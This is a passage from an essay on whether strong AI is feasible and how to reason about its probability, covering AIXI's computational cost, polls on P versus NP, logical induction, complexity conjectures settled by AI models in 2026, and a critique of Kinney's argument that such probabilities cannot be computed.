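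Some philosophers instead give more weight to hypotheses on which there are more observers. They would count our existence as strong evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Philosophers do not agree on which rule is right. Evidence from other animals avoids some of the difficulty. Crows and octopuses can solve complicated problems, and their ancestors separated from ours long before either group became clever. People could have existed even if crows and octopuses had been stupid, so a selection effect does not explain these animals' abilities.

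A selection effect can explain an unlikely event only if the universe is large enough that the event would probably happen somewhere. With 10²⁴ planets, an event with a probability of one in 10²⁰ per planet will almost certainly happen on at least one. But an event with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰¹, would need a far larger universe. A selection effect also can't make anyone observe something impossible, so it doesn't weaken the proof that matter can be intelligent. Even if intelligence evolved through extreme luck, engineers don't need the same luck, because they can study existing brains and human writing.

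### AIXI and the price of possibility

Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent. It works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then rates a way of acting, or policy, p by the formula

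V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p, q)

The sum covers every program q that describes a possible environment. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(p, q) is the total future reward that p would earn in that environment. A 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI follows the policy with the highest rating.

Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward when the environments have these weights. The theory requires the environment to be computable, but it need not be ergodic and can keep changing. Mathematicians can therefore describe optimal learning in a non-ergodic world, contrary to what Landgrebe and Smith's argument might suggest. But AIXI is uncomputable, so machines can only approximate it.

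Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, described a version that a computer could run in principle, now known as AIXI-tl. Its user sets a maximum length, l bits, for the programs it considers and a maximum number of steps, t, that each may take per cycle. It then works as follows:

1. Check every possible proof up to a chosen length, and keep each program of at most l bits that one of them proves never to overestimate its future reward.
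2. In each cycle, run all these programs for at most t steps each. Each one proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow.
3. Take the action with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that AIXI-tl's estimates are always at least as high as those of any program that passes these checks. If a program with human abilities passed them, AIXI-tl should match it. In that conditional sense, complete instructions for building strong AI have existed since 2000.

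The cost of each cycle is of order t × 2ˡ, because there are about 2ˡ programs to run. A program of 1,000 bits takes up as much space as 125 characters of plain text, less than a full text message. With l = 1,000,

2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.07 × 10³⁰¹

If t is a billion steps, each action takes about 10³¹⁰ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years to choose one action, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Even if every atom in the observable universe were such a computer, the choice would take more than 10²⁰⁴ years. A single computer could complete a cycle in about one second only if l were limited to 30 bits, or less than four characters.

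Checking the proofs takes even longer, although AIXI-tl only has to do it once. Hutter says this takes on the order of m² × 2ᵐ steps, where m is the maximum proof length in bits and is typically much greater than l. For proofs of up to 10,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰¹⁸ steps. Hutter calls the factor of 2ˡ unreasonably large and thinks a direct implementation would work, at best, in toy environments.

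These numbers measure the computation needed for one extremely wasteful way of finding a good program, so they do not show that strong AI is infeasible. If a program with human abilities needs only a billion steps per action, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second could run it at a billion actions per second. The rest of AIXI-tl's computation goes to running every other program. When strong AI arrives depends on how quickly people can find a suitable program without trying them all, and Hutter's theorem gives no information about that.

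Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, suggest that training a large model to predict text may approximate the way AIXI makes predictions, but they call the arguments for taking this approach beyond human level neither complete nor conclusive. They also say that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which people can understand without immediately knowing how to build an engine. Someone who understood AIXI-tl perfectly in 2000 could not have used it to work out whether machines would start solving famous mathematical problems in 2026 or in 2600.

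## How computer scientists put odds on unproved statements

The Ingenia theorem and Kinney's argument that probabilities are too hard to calculate both assume that P and NP are different. Nobody has proved that they are, but most computer scientists are confident of it. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled computer scientists on the question three times.

### Gasarch's polls

Gasarch conducted the first poll by posting questions to newsgroups and emailing theorists whose addresses he had (*The P=?NP Poll*, 2002). He conducted the second by email and through his blog (*SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, 2012), and the third on SurveyMonkey (*SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, 2019).

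| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| P ≠ NP | 61% | 83% | 88% |
| P = NP | 9% | 8% | 12% |
| Any other answer, such as "don't know" | 30% | 9% | 0% |
| Expected a solution before 2100 | 62% | 53% | 66% |

Most of the large apparent rise in confidence that P ≠ NP comes from a decline in answers that chose neither side. Among people who chose a side, 87% chose P ≠ NP in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Gasarch suspects that SurveyMonkey's yes-or-no format discouraged unusual answers in the 2019 poll, though he also thinks the field has matured.

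These percentages show how many people chose each answer, not how sure they were. If everyone were 60% sure that P ≠ NP, a yes-or-no poll would show 100% support. Gasarch did not ask people how sure they were, but in each of the first two polls about 11% of those who chose P ≠ NP volunteered that they had doubts. In 2019, 99% of the respondents he knew to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the rest. The leaders of the field were less united than that group in the 2012 poll. Of 21 respondents who had won major prizes or belonged to the US national academies, 17 chose P ≠ NP, two chose P = NP and two didn't know.

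Respondents were bad at predicting when the problem would be solved. In 2002, 17 people expected a solution before 2020, including the Turing Award winner Juris Hartmanis, who named 2012. Another respondent remembered telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that someone would certainly solve it by 1990. Clyde Kruskal wanted to "be wrong only once", so in 2019 he repeated his answer from the first poll, 2036.

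### What counts as evidence for a conjecture

Richard Karp, who showed in 1972 that many well-known problems are among the hardest in NP, told Gasarch that his only argument for P ≠ NP was that everyone who had tried to find a polynomial-time method for one of these problems had failed. Others think this is ample evidence. Scott Aaronson told Gasarch that he believed P ≠ NP on much the same grounds as he believed that a 500-foot robotic marmoset from Venus would not eat him the next day. Boaz Barak agreed with Aaronson's remark that physicists with this much evidence would have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature.

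How much the failures are worth depends on how likely they would be if P and NP were equal. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in P ≠ NP, and thinks that if P = NP, there is a 0.8 chance that somebody would have found a fast method by now. The failures then raise the credence to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

If the chance of finding a method by now is only 0.1, the credence rises to just 0.53. Donald Knuth gave Gasarch a reason to take the lower figure seriously, which is that P = NP would mean only that a polynomial-time method exists, not that anyone knows it. Mathematicians have proved that such methods exist for a large class of problems about networks, but have found them for only a few. The failure to find a fast method is therefore better evidence that no simple one exists than that P ≠ NP. The difference hardly matters to engineers, since they can't use a method that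 nobody can find.

Counting attempted proofs can't replace judging their quality. Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of claimed solutions to the P versus NP problem, and Ken Regan (2020), in *our thoughts on pnp*, counted 62 for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP among its 116 entries. A count alone would favor P = NP. Regan suggests that it attracts more claims because people find it easier to imagine one method that works than to rule out infinitely many.

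Failing to find a counterexample can also mislead. A standard formula for estimating how many primes are below a given number gives too high an answer in every case that anyone has checked directly. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low an answer infinitely often. The smallest such number that mathematicians have roughly located has 317 digits.

A conjecture also gains support when somebody proves one of its consequences. If A implies B, then

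P(A|B) = P(A) / P(B)

Someone who gives A a credence of 0.5 and B 0.6 should therefore raise A to about 0.83 on learning that B is true. A consequence that everyone already expected adds almost nothing, because P(B) was already close to 1. A also becomes less credible if it implies something absurd. Many people reject P = NP for this reason, since it would mean that any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly, however little structure the problem has.

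Researchers also ask whether a conjecture fits with what they know about similar problems. This is harder to put into numbers, and it has misled them before. In his introduction to the 2012 poll, Lane Hemaspaandra listed several beliefs that most theorists once held about how complexity classes relate, three of which turned out to be false. For instance, Adi Shamir proved that a checker with limited computing power can verify the solution to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory by questioning an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover, which few people had expected.

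### Why ordinary probability theory struggles

In ordinary probability theory, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The axioms of arithmetic imply every theorem, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of all the theorems, including those nobody has proved yet.

Nobody has calculated the digit in the 10³⁰th decimal place of pi, and most people would say there is a 10% chance that it is 7. But the axioms of mathematics already determine the digit, so probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. It doesn't provide a way to choose between the two, or to decide how to spend limited time finding out. A credence of 0.97 in P ≠ NP has the same problem if either P ≠ NP or its negation is provable.

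The traditional defence of the rules of probability is the Dutch book argument that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks the rules a set of bets that is certain to lose money. However, someone who offers odds of 10% on the digit of pi is safe from any bookmaker who can't calculate the digit either.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, built a theory on this idea. They describe a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The market has these parts:

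- A deductive process, which proves more statements every day.
- Prices, which a computer program sets each day for every statement.
- Traders, which are programs that look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell. On day n, a trader's running time may be at most polynomial in n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent, under the rules of "and", "or" and "not", with what the deductive process has proved so far. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this amounts to a Dutch book argument in which the bookmakers are programs with limited computing power.

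Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can generate such prices. For any single trader, the program can find prices at which the trader doesn't trade, because the theory requires a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader who bought at any price below 10 cents and sold at 10 cents or more would trade at every price, but one whose purchases shrink gradually to nothing as the price approaches 10 cents will stop there. Each day, the program adds more traders to a combined "supertrader" and sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit.

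Suppose that on day n the market offers shares in the statement "the digit of pi in decimal place 2ⁿ is 7". On day 40 this is roughly the trillionth digit, and by day 100 it is beyond the 10³⁰th. The time needed to calculate the digit grows exponentially with n, so the traders have to bet before they can work it out. The deductive process eventually proves or disproves the statement, which settles the bets.

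If the market keeps charging 15 cents, a trader can sell shares. After 1,000 sales it has taken in $150. If about one digit in ten is a 7, it pays out about $100, for a profit of about $50. To limit its possible losses, it must wait for old bets to settle before making many new ones, but it has unlimited time. If the market keeps charging 5 cents, another trader can make a similar profit by buying. As long as no trader can find a pattern in these digits that improves predictions, the price has to approach 10 cents.

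Traders also force related prices to be consistent. If shares in the ten possible values of one digit cost $1.10 in total, a trader can sell one of each and make 10 cents whatever the digit is, since exactly one share will pay out $1. Over time, their total price has to approach $1.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. The price of any provable statement approaches $1 and the price of any disprovable one approaches $0, but on any particular day the price can be almost anything. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit in a million days. The theory therefore doesn't determine what probability P ≠ NP should have today. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is also far too slow for practical use. But they did show that a reasoner can consistently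 hold credences between 0 and 1 about unproved mathematics and improve them over time.

### Confident beliefs that fell in 2026

The pi example works because the market gets endless feedback on similar questions. The main conjectures in complexity theory stayed open for decades, so complexity theorists got very little feedback until the autumn of 2026, when they got a lot.

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about n² steps. Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better, but in 1960 a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one that did. Later methods treat each number as a signal and use the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the number of steps to the order of n log n. Most experts believed this was the limit, because nobody had found a faster way to compute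 the Fourier transform since the 1960s.

In October 2026 OpenAI released algorithms that beat n log n for both multiplication and the Fourier transform. thezvi called the multiplication result probably the most shocking of the release and thought very few people would have predicted it. The improvement was tiny. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time for the Fourier transform as n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Ignoring constant factors, that saves less than one step in a trillion for a signal of 10¹⁸ samples.

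A much larger improvement followed on 24 November. OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform takes about n√(log n) steps, and no fewer, in the linear-circuit model, where a program may only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the main result has a computer-checked proof in Lean. For 10¹⁸ samples, replacing log n with its square root reduces the factor multiplying n from about 60 to about 8. People had been wrong about the limit by a factor that grows with the size of the signal, and for sixty years nobody had found even a trillionth of the improvement.

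The exponential time hypothesis was also refuted. It holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition mentions at most three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), hundreds of studies relied on it. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation found by a model. Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, was surprised. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted it for years, felt vindicated.

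In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Williams had explained his doubts about a stronger version of the hypothesis, which holds that no method for SAT is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. He said that researchers had found faster methods for similar problems, such as subset sum (finding a group of numbers with a given total), and he saw no reason why SAT should be special. His attempts to refute the stronger hypothesis all failed, but he learned enough from them to solve other problems, so he kept working as if it were false. Other people took these failures as support for the hypothesis.

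The table adds some other conjectures that people and AI models settled in those two months.

| Conjecture | Opinion beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication needs about n log n steps | Most experts believed it | False |
| Finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero needs about n² steps | A standard assumption for decades | False |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Many relied on it; Williams doubted it | False |
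| Unique Games Conjecture: even very rough solutions to certain puzzles are NP-hard to find | Experts disagreed | True |
| L = BPL: random choices don't help programs that have very little memory | Most specialists expected it | True |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP | Most experts believed it | True |

The L = BPL result shows that slow progress toward a proof can be poor evidence that a statement is false. In 2012 Aaronson was about as sure of a closely related statement, L = RL, as he was of P ≠ NP. By 2019 Gasarch thought that L = RL seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier, and added "Maybe it's not true!" L = RL turned out to be true but hard to prove.

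### What these cases show about calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with probabilities recorded in advance. For these conjectures, there are mostly reports of what "most experts" believed.

There is also no list of all the conjectures that experts were equally sure of. People who claimed to be 99% sure each time should expect three failures out of 300, but three out of six would be a terrible record. The failures are also more likely to end up in a table like the one above, because they were surprising and attracted attention.

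A further bias affects claims that no faster method exists. They are usually much harder to prove than to refute, because a proof must rule out every possible method, while a refutation needs only one faster method. False claims will therefore be overrepresented among those that get settled.

One question in Gasarch's third poll depends on this difference. He asked only people who believed P ≠ NP whether they would change their minds if three eminent theorists came to their door at 3 a.m., told them that someone had solved P versus NP, and left without saying which way it went. Of the 89 who answered, 72 kept their opinion and 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch was surprised that so few switched, and said that he would switch.

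Whether to switch depends on how much easier a proof of P = NP would be to find than a proof of P ≠ NP. Someone with a credence of 0.97 in P ≠ NP should switch if a sudden solution is more than about 32 times (0.97/0.03) as likely when P = NP as when P ≠ NP. Some respondents said they didn't switch because the three theorists at the door all believe P ≠ NP.

The cases from 2026 show that it is unwise to be nearly certain of a belief that rests mainly on nobody having found a faster method, especially the belief that the best known method is exactly optimal. P ≠ NP is a safer claim because it excludes only polynomial-time methods. The exponential time hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP can be true even if the hypothesis is false. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* makes the same point about the new algorithm, which is still slower than polynomial.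 With a million variables, the running time Aaronson gives for it is a number with about 100,000 digits.

Even so, the refutation should lower some people's confidence in P ≠ NP. Suppose someone gave P ≠ NP a credence of 0.97 and the hypothesis 0.85. That left 0.12 for the possibility that the hypothesis is false but P ≠ NP is true, and 0.03 for P = NP. After the refutation, their credence in P ≠ NP should fall to 0.12/0.15, or 0.8. Someone who started with the same credence in P ≠ NP but gave the hypothesis only 0.6 should fall to about 0.93.

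A drop of this size would hardly affect the arguments about strong AI. In the earlier example, a sympathetic reader of the Ingenia theorem gave 0.97 credence to the claim that NP-hard problems have no fast method, and about 0.05 to all four claims together. Replacing 0.97 with 0.8 lowers the joint credence to 0.04. The claim that human behaviour is too hard to learn is far more doubtful than P ≠ NP.

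### Fortnow's forecast

In June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow forecast that nobody would settle P versus NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He reasoned in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2026) that AI had failed on hundreds of problems for each one it had solved, and that a "huge chasm" separated the solved problems from the Millennium Prize problems. He also couldn't get a model to write a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P.

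Fortnow's main reason was that nobody has a workable approach. A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every polynomial-time method, including ones that work for reasons nobody would think of. The only general way to handle an arbitrary program is to run it, and theorists proved in the 1970s that arguments based on this alone can't settle the question. Fortnow advised anyone who wanted to try to start with something much easier, such as proving that no method solves SAT in n² steps.

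One reader objected that the halting problem proof also rules out infinitely many programs, yet is short. Another replied that showing no program can ever do something is much easier than showing no program can do it quickly. The first reader also suggested that a proof might combine three or four areas of mathematics that no single person has mastered, which would suit an AI.

Some of Fortnow's reasons soon looked weaker. Within six months, AI models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, with Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the chasm was narrower than it had seemed. Models also produced Lean proofs of major results in complexity theory, including VP ≠ VNP. Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, also failed to foresee a result. After OpenAI found a way in October to multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, he wondered whether anyone would improve on it, but didn't consider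 that somebody might prove it optimal. OpenAI did so in November for programs that use only ordinary arithmetic.

Fortnow repeated the forecast on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where he compared having language models work on P versus NP to getting cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon. He considers VP ≠ VNP a major result, but notes that it concerns programs that can only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary programs. The methods behind it don't carry over to P versus NP.

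Researchers have also made some progress on ordinary circuits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Williams and Or Zamir noticed an unadvertised result in OpenAI's matrix paper. The result shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows slightly faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been trying to prove a bound of this sort since the early 1970s. To prove P ≠ NP in the same way, they would need to show that the number of gates needed for some problem in NP grows faster than every power of the input's length.

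Fortnow has not always been so definite. In 2002 he called any guess about the date meaningless, since a solution might take five years or 500. In 2019 he joked that he would always say 50 years, because the remaining wait is random and doesn't depend on how long people have already waited. If the joke is taken literally, with an average wait of 50 years, the chance of a solution within 30 years would be 1 − e^(−30/50), or about 45%.

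Aaronson has moved in the opposite direction. In 2012 he could not say whether a proof would take decades, centuries or millennia. Root.cz reports that after the results of November 2026, he felt for the first time that one might not be far away. The article itself adds that many of the new results draw on one mathematical framework, based on the geometry of tensors, and that the models are apparently developing general tools as well as solving individual problems.

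## Arguments that the probability cannot be computed or predicted

Some philosophers argue that it is a mistake to guess the answers to certain questions about the future. David Kinney argues that calculating probabilities is so hard that nobody's estimate for strong AI deserves much trust. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, and Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses this argument against forecasts of AGI. Neither argument implies that strong AI is unlikely, since both would undermine low estimates as much as high ones.

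### Kinney's three premises

Kinney's target is longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. Many longtermists want to spend money now on preventing catastrophes that may never happen, including ones caused by AI. Kinney argues from three premises:

1. If an event might happen and would be bad enough, people should take costly steps to prevent it, however unlikely it is.
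2. If an event will not happen, they should take no costly steps to prevent it.
3. There may be no efficient method that takes any theory of how events are related, and any disastrous event, and works out whether the theory allows that event to happen.

If all three premises are true, there may be no efficient method for deciding which catastrophes to work on. Under the first two, that decision depends on whether a catastrophe's probability is exactly zero or slightly more than zero. For example, it would be terrible if Venus left its orbit tomorrow and hit the Earth, but it won't, so nobody should spend anything on preventing it.

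### A belief network worked by hand

Kinney represents a theory as a belief network. Here is a small one about strong AI, with invented numbers:

- M: today's methods are good enough for strong AI. Its probability is 0.4.
- I: investment in AI keeps growing for ten years. Its probability is 0.5, whether or not M is true.
- A: somebody builds strong AI within ten years. Its probability depends on M and I.

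| M | I | Probability of this combination | Probability of A in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| True | False | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| False | True | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| False | False | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of A is the sum of the last column, 0.25. The network also allows reasoning in the other direction. If somebody builds strong AI within ten years, the probability that today's methods were good enough rises from 0.4 to (0.16 + 0.06) / 0.25 = 0.88.

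This method is infeasible for large networks because every extra proposition doubles the number of combinations. A hundred propositions have about 10³⁰ combinations. Faster methods exist for some large networks. For example, in a chain of 1,000 propositions where each depends only on the one before, a computer can work along the chain with two multiplications and an addition per step. Kinney acknowledges that such methods exist for networks with few links.

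### Cooper's theorem

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given proposition in a belief network has a probability above zero. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do this for every network.

The proof turns SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, into a question about a network. The network has a proposition for each variable, with a probability of 1/2. It also has a proposition for each condition, which is certainly true if the variables satisfy the condition and certainly false if they don't. A final proposition, F, is true only if every condition is. With n variables there are 2ⁿ equally likely choices of true and false, so

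P(F) = k / 2ⁿ

where k is the number of choices that satisfy all the conditions. F has a positive probability exactly when the SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for Cooper's problem would therefore solve SAT quickly too.

Kinney applies this argument to a survey of machine learning researchers, who on average gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. He concludes that there is no reason to think anyone, "even a top ML researcher", can compute from a theory of intelligence and computing whether such AI is possible.

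Computers can do such calculations by going through every combination, but it may take too long. Kinney's argument is therefore about feasibility, although at one point he writes as if computers could not do the calculations at all.

Cooper's network is hard because it contains probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. If every number in a network's tables lies strictly between 0 and 1, no calculation is needed to know that every combination, and therefore every proposition, has a positive probability. Even a network with zeros can be easy. In the example, the first row of the table shows that A has a positive probability.

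One combination with a positive probability is enough to show that a theory allows an event, and checking a suggested combination takes about one multiplication per proposition. Showing that a theory rules an event out requires showing that no such combination exists. If a theory of intelligence were a huge and tangled network, Cooper's theorem would be a greater obstacle to proving that the theory rules out strong AI than to showing that it allows it.

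### Probabilities above a threshold

People mostly want to know whether the probability of strong AI is large enough to matter, not whether it is exactly zero. Kinney considers a longtermist who assumes a maximum possible harm and a minimum cost for any useful precaution. If that harm is equivalent to losing $1 quadrillion and that cost is $1 million, acting can be justified only if the probability is above one in a billion.

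Kinney claims to prove that, for any threshold ε between 0 and 0.5, it is NP-hard to decide whether a proposition V has a probability above ε. He starts from Shimony's 1994 result that it is NP-hard to decide whether any assignment of truth values to all the propositions has a probability above a given number p. Kinney argues that a fast method for deciding thresholds would establish that either V or its negation has a probability above ε. From this he infers that some full assignment has a probability above a certain bound, which would answer Shimony's question quickly.

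The proof fails because the threshold method finds only what is already true of every network. The probabilities of V and its negation add up to 1, so one of them is always at least 0.5 and therefore above ε. The consequence drawn from this is also true of every network, since n propositions have 2ⁿ assignments and at least one must have a probability of 1/2ⁿ or more. This doesn't answer Shimony's question for the values of p that make it hard.

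Kinney's claim is nevertheless true, and it follows from Cooper's theorem. Add one proposition, W, to Cooper's network. Let W be certain if F is true, and let it have probability ε if F is false. Then

P(W) = P(F) + ε(1 − P(F)) = ε + (1 − ε)P(F)

which is above ε exactly when P(F) is above zero. A fast method for thresholds would therefore solve Cooper's problem, and this argument works for any threshold between 0 and 1, including those above 0.5.

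The hard cases require distinguishing between nearly equal probabilities. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that exactly one of 2¹⁰⁰ choices satisfies the conditions. The probability of W then exceeds 0.1 by less than 10⁻³⁰. It may be infeasible to determine whether the probability is exactly 0.1 or slightly higher, but the difference is too small to matter to anyone deciding what to do about AI.

### Approximate answers

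One reply to Kinney is that an approximate probability is good enough. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that a computer can efficiently estimate the probability of any proposition in a belief network if it can make random choices. In the example, it would draw M and I at random with their stated probabilities, then draw A using the table, and repeat. The share of runs in which A is true approaches 0.25.

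A standard formula says that

ln(2/δ) / (2m²)

runs are enough for an estimate within a margin m of the right answer, with a probability of at most δ of missing it. For a margin of 0.05 and a δ of one in 10,000, that is about 2,000 runs. Larger networks make each run slower but don't require more runs.

Kinney replies that computing time rises quickly as the estimate becomes more accurate, because the number of runs grows with 1/m², where m is the margin of error. If an estimate with a margin of 0.05 takes one minute, a margin of 0.025 takes four minutes. A margin of 0.0001 is 500 times smaller than 0.05, so it takes 500² = 250,000 minutes, or about 174 days.

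The arithmetic is right, but the one minute is an arbitrary starting point. A margin of 0.0001 requires about 500 million runs, which an ordinary computer could do in minutes for a small network. The runs are also independent, so even if they would take one computer 174 days, a thousand computers could finish them in about four hours.

Kinney is right that small margins of error matter for very unlikely catastrophes. Sampling with a margin of 0.0001 cannot distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero. But published estimates for strong AI are rarely that low, and a margin of 0.05 is already more precise than the inputs justify, since nobody could show that M should have a probability of 0.4 rather than 0.45.

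His better reply concerns evidence. People want to update their probabilities as they observe the world, but Dagum and Luby also proved that, under standard assumptions, no method can efficiently estimate probabilities given evidence in every network. Simple simulation, for example, is inefficient because it must discard every run that contradicts the evidence. If the evidence consists of 20 independent observations, each with a 50% probability, only about one run in a million remains.

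In 1997, Dagum and Luby published a faster method for networks without probabilities of 0 or 1. Kinney objects that anyone who uses it has to assume that every event in the network has a positive probability, when the dispute is about which events do. But someone can have a positive credence in strong AI just because they haven't ruled it out, without assuming that it is possible.

### The models people actually use

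One of Kinney's readers pointed out that nobody who gives a probability for strong AI got it by solving an intractable network, because they could not have finished the calculation. The reader concluded that the simple models people do use should be judged by whether they make good predictions.

Kinney accepts that people reason well about some uncertain situations. A tennis player, for example, may have an almost perfect sense of what will follow each possible return of serve. But he suspects that someone who gives an event a positive probability may be contradicting their other beliefs, and checking for such contradictions is in general intractable. This is probably true of everyone, and it also applies to beliefs about trains and the weather, which people can still use to plan journeys.

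He also says that a small network with a node for an AI catastrophe would not justify the number it produced, because intelligence is so complex that it needs careful and elaborate modelling. This is a good criticism, since the 0.25 in the example is only as reliable as the six invented numbers used to calculate it. But it is a criticism of the evidence, and it would be just as strong if P equalled NP.

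Kinney's comparison of AI with climate change also relies on data rather than on Cooper's theorem. He agrees that scientists can tell that a climate catastrophe has a positive probability, because data support the relevant models and the calculations are efficient enough. He thinks no such models exist for AI. He adds that science has most trouble with things larger than particles and smaller than planets, a range that includes both climate and AI. Cooper's theorem cannot explain why one forecast deserves more trust than the other, since it covers networks about the atmosphere as much as networks about intelligence.

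The theorem has the same gap as the Ingenia theorem, because it is about the hardest networks and nobody has shown that useful theories of AI are among them. It would also count against what Kinney himself recommends. He wants effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, to return to helping people in need today, and he cites Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Another reader pointed out that the full consequences of saving the child are as hard to calculate as anything else. Kinney could reasonably answer that the child is visibly drowning and a rescuer can clearly help, but this means that people can know enough to act without solving the whole network.

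Distrusting experts, as Kinney does, gives a reader no reason to lower their probability of strong AI to zero. Suppose the reader would have said 40% on their own, a researcher says 90%, and there is an even chance that the researcher's figure is worthless. A reasonable credence is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, or 65%. If the reader becomes certain that the figure is worthless, their credence returns to 40%.

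### Copied brains and unfinished calculations

Another objection is that people can show strong AI is possible without calculating with a network. If the mind is physical, engineers could in principle scan the brain of someone as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann and run the copy faster than the original. The copy would be better than most people at most intellectual tasks. The objector accepted that this would be very difficult and offered it only as a proof of concept.

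Kinney first answered that a faster von Neumann would still need exponential time to solve belief networks. P ≠ NP implies only the weaker claim that the time grows faster than any polynomial, and strong AI doesn't have to solve every belief network, since people can't either. His later replies are more relevant. Some of the brain's computing might happen inside neurons, in which case a copy of the connections between them would leave out something important. There may also be physical limits on how fast a brain's computations can run, so speeding up a brain might be like accelerating an object past the speed of light, which is easy to imagine but physically impossible.

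The comparison with light is weak, because neurons are slow. They fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times a second. Strong AI also needs only human ability, so a copy of a brain that ran at the original's speed would be enough. If neurons compute internally, the copy would have to be more detailed, which would take more computing power but wouldn't make it impossible. Kinney is right that being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible, but the case for copying a brain rests on Deutsch's argument from physics, and a reader can judge its premises one at a time.

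Kinney also denies that people should give an event a positive probability merely because they cannot work out whether their theory allows it. If someone's beliefs imply that the probability of strong AI is either 0 or 0.2, and they can't tell which, weighting the two equally gives 0.1. Kinney points out that 0.1 might contradict their other beliefs, since the probability those beliefs imply could be 0.

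That is a real drawback, but choosing 0 is worse. Someone with a credence of 0 should be willing to bet everything they own against a penny. The usual rule for learning from evidence multiplies the old credence by some factor, so their credence would also stay at 0 whatever they learned. Adopting such a credence before finishing the calculation would be reckless.

When a reader mentioned logical induction, a theory that treats market prices of unproved statements as their probabilities, Kinney called it ingenious but was nervous about using it to decide how to act. He objected that it allows almost any probability early on, including zero, which is a fair complaint. He also feared that if people avoided zero as a precaution, they would put ever more resources into preventing ever less likely catastrophes. That problem concerns how much weight tiny probabilities should have in decisions, and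 it would arise even if people could calculate every probability perfectly.

### Modelling instead of forecasting

Kinney recommends that people worried about a catastrophe spend less effort on forecasting and more on modelling the system that might cause it. Kinney says they should compare the model with data, refine it, and use it only if the calculations are tractable.

This is good advice wherever data exist. A model's assumptions are explicit, so critics can challenge each one, which they can't do with an expert's bare estimate of 60%. But modelling doesn't remove the need for expert judgement. Masrani quotes a 2008 survey of climate scientists that Nate Silver described in *The Signal and the Noise*. Of those surveyed, 94% agreed climate change was happening, but only 19% thought computer models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. Anyone using the models has to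 decide how far to trust them, and the modellers' own opinions are some of the best evidence on that.

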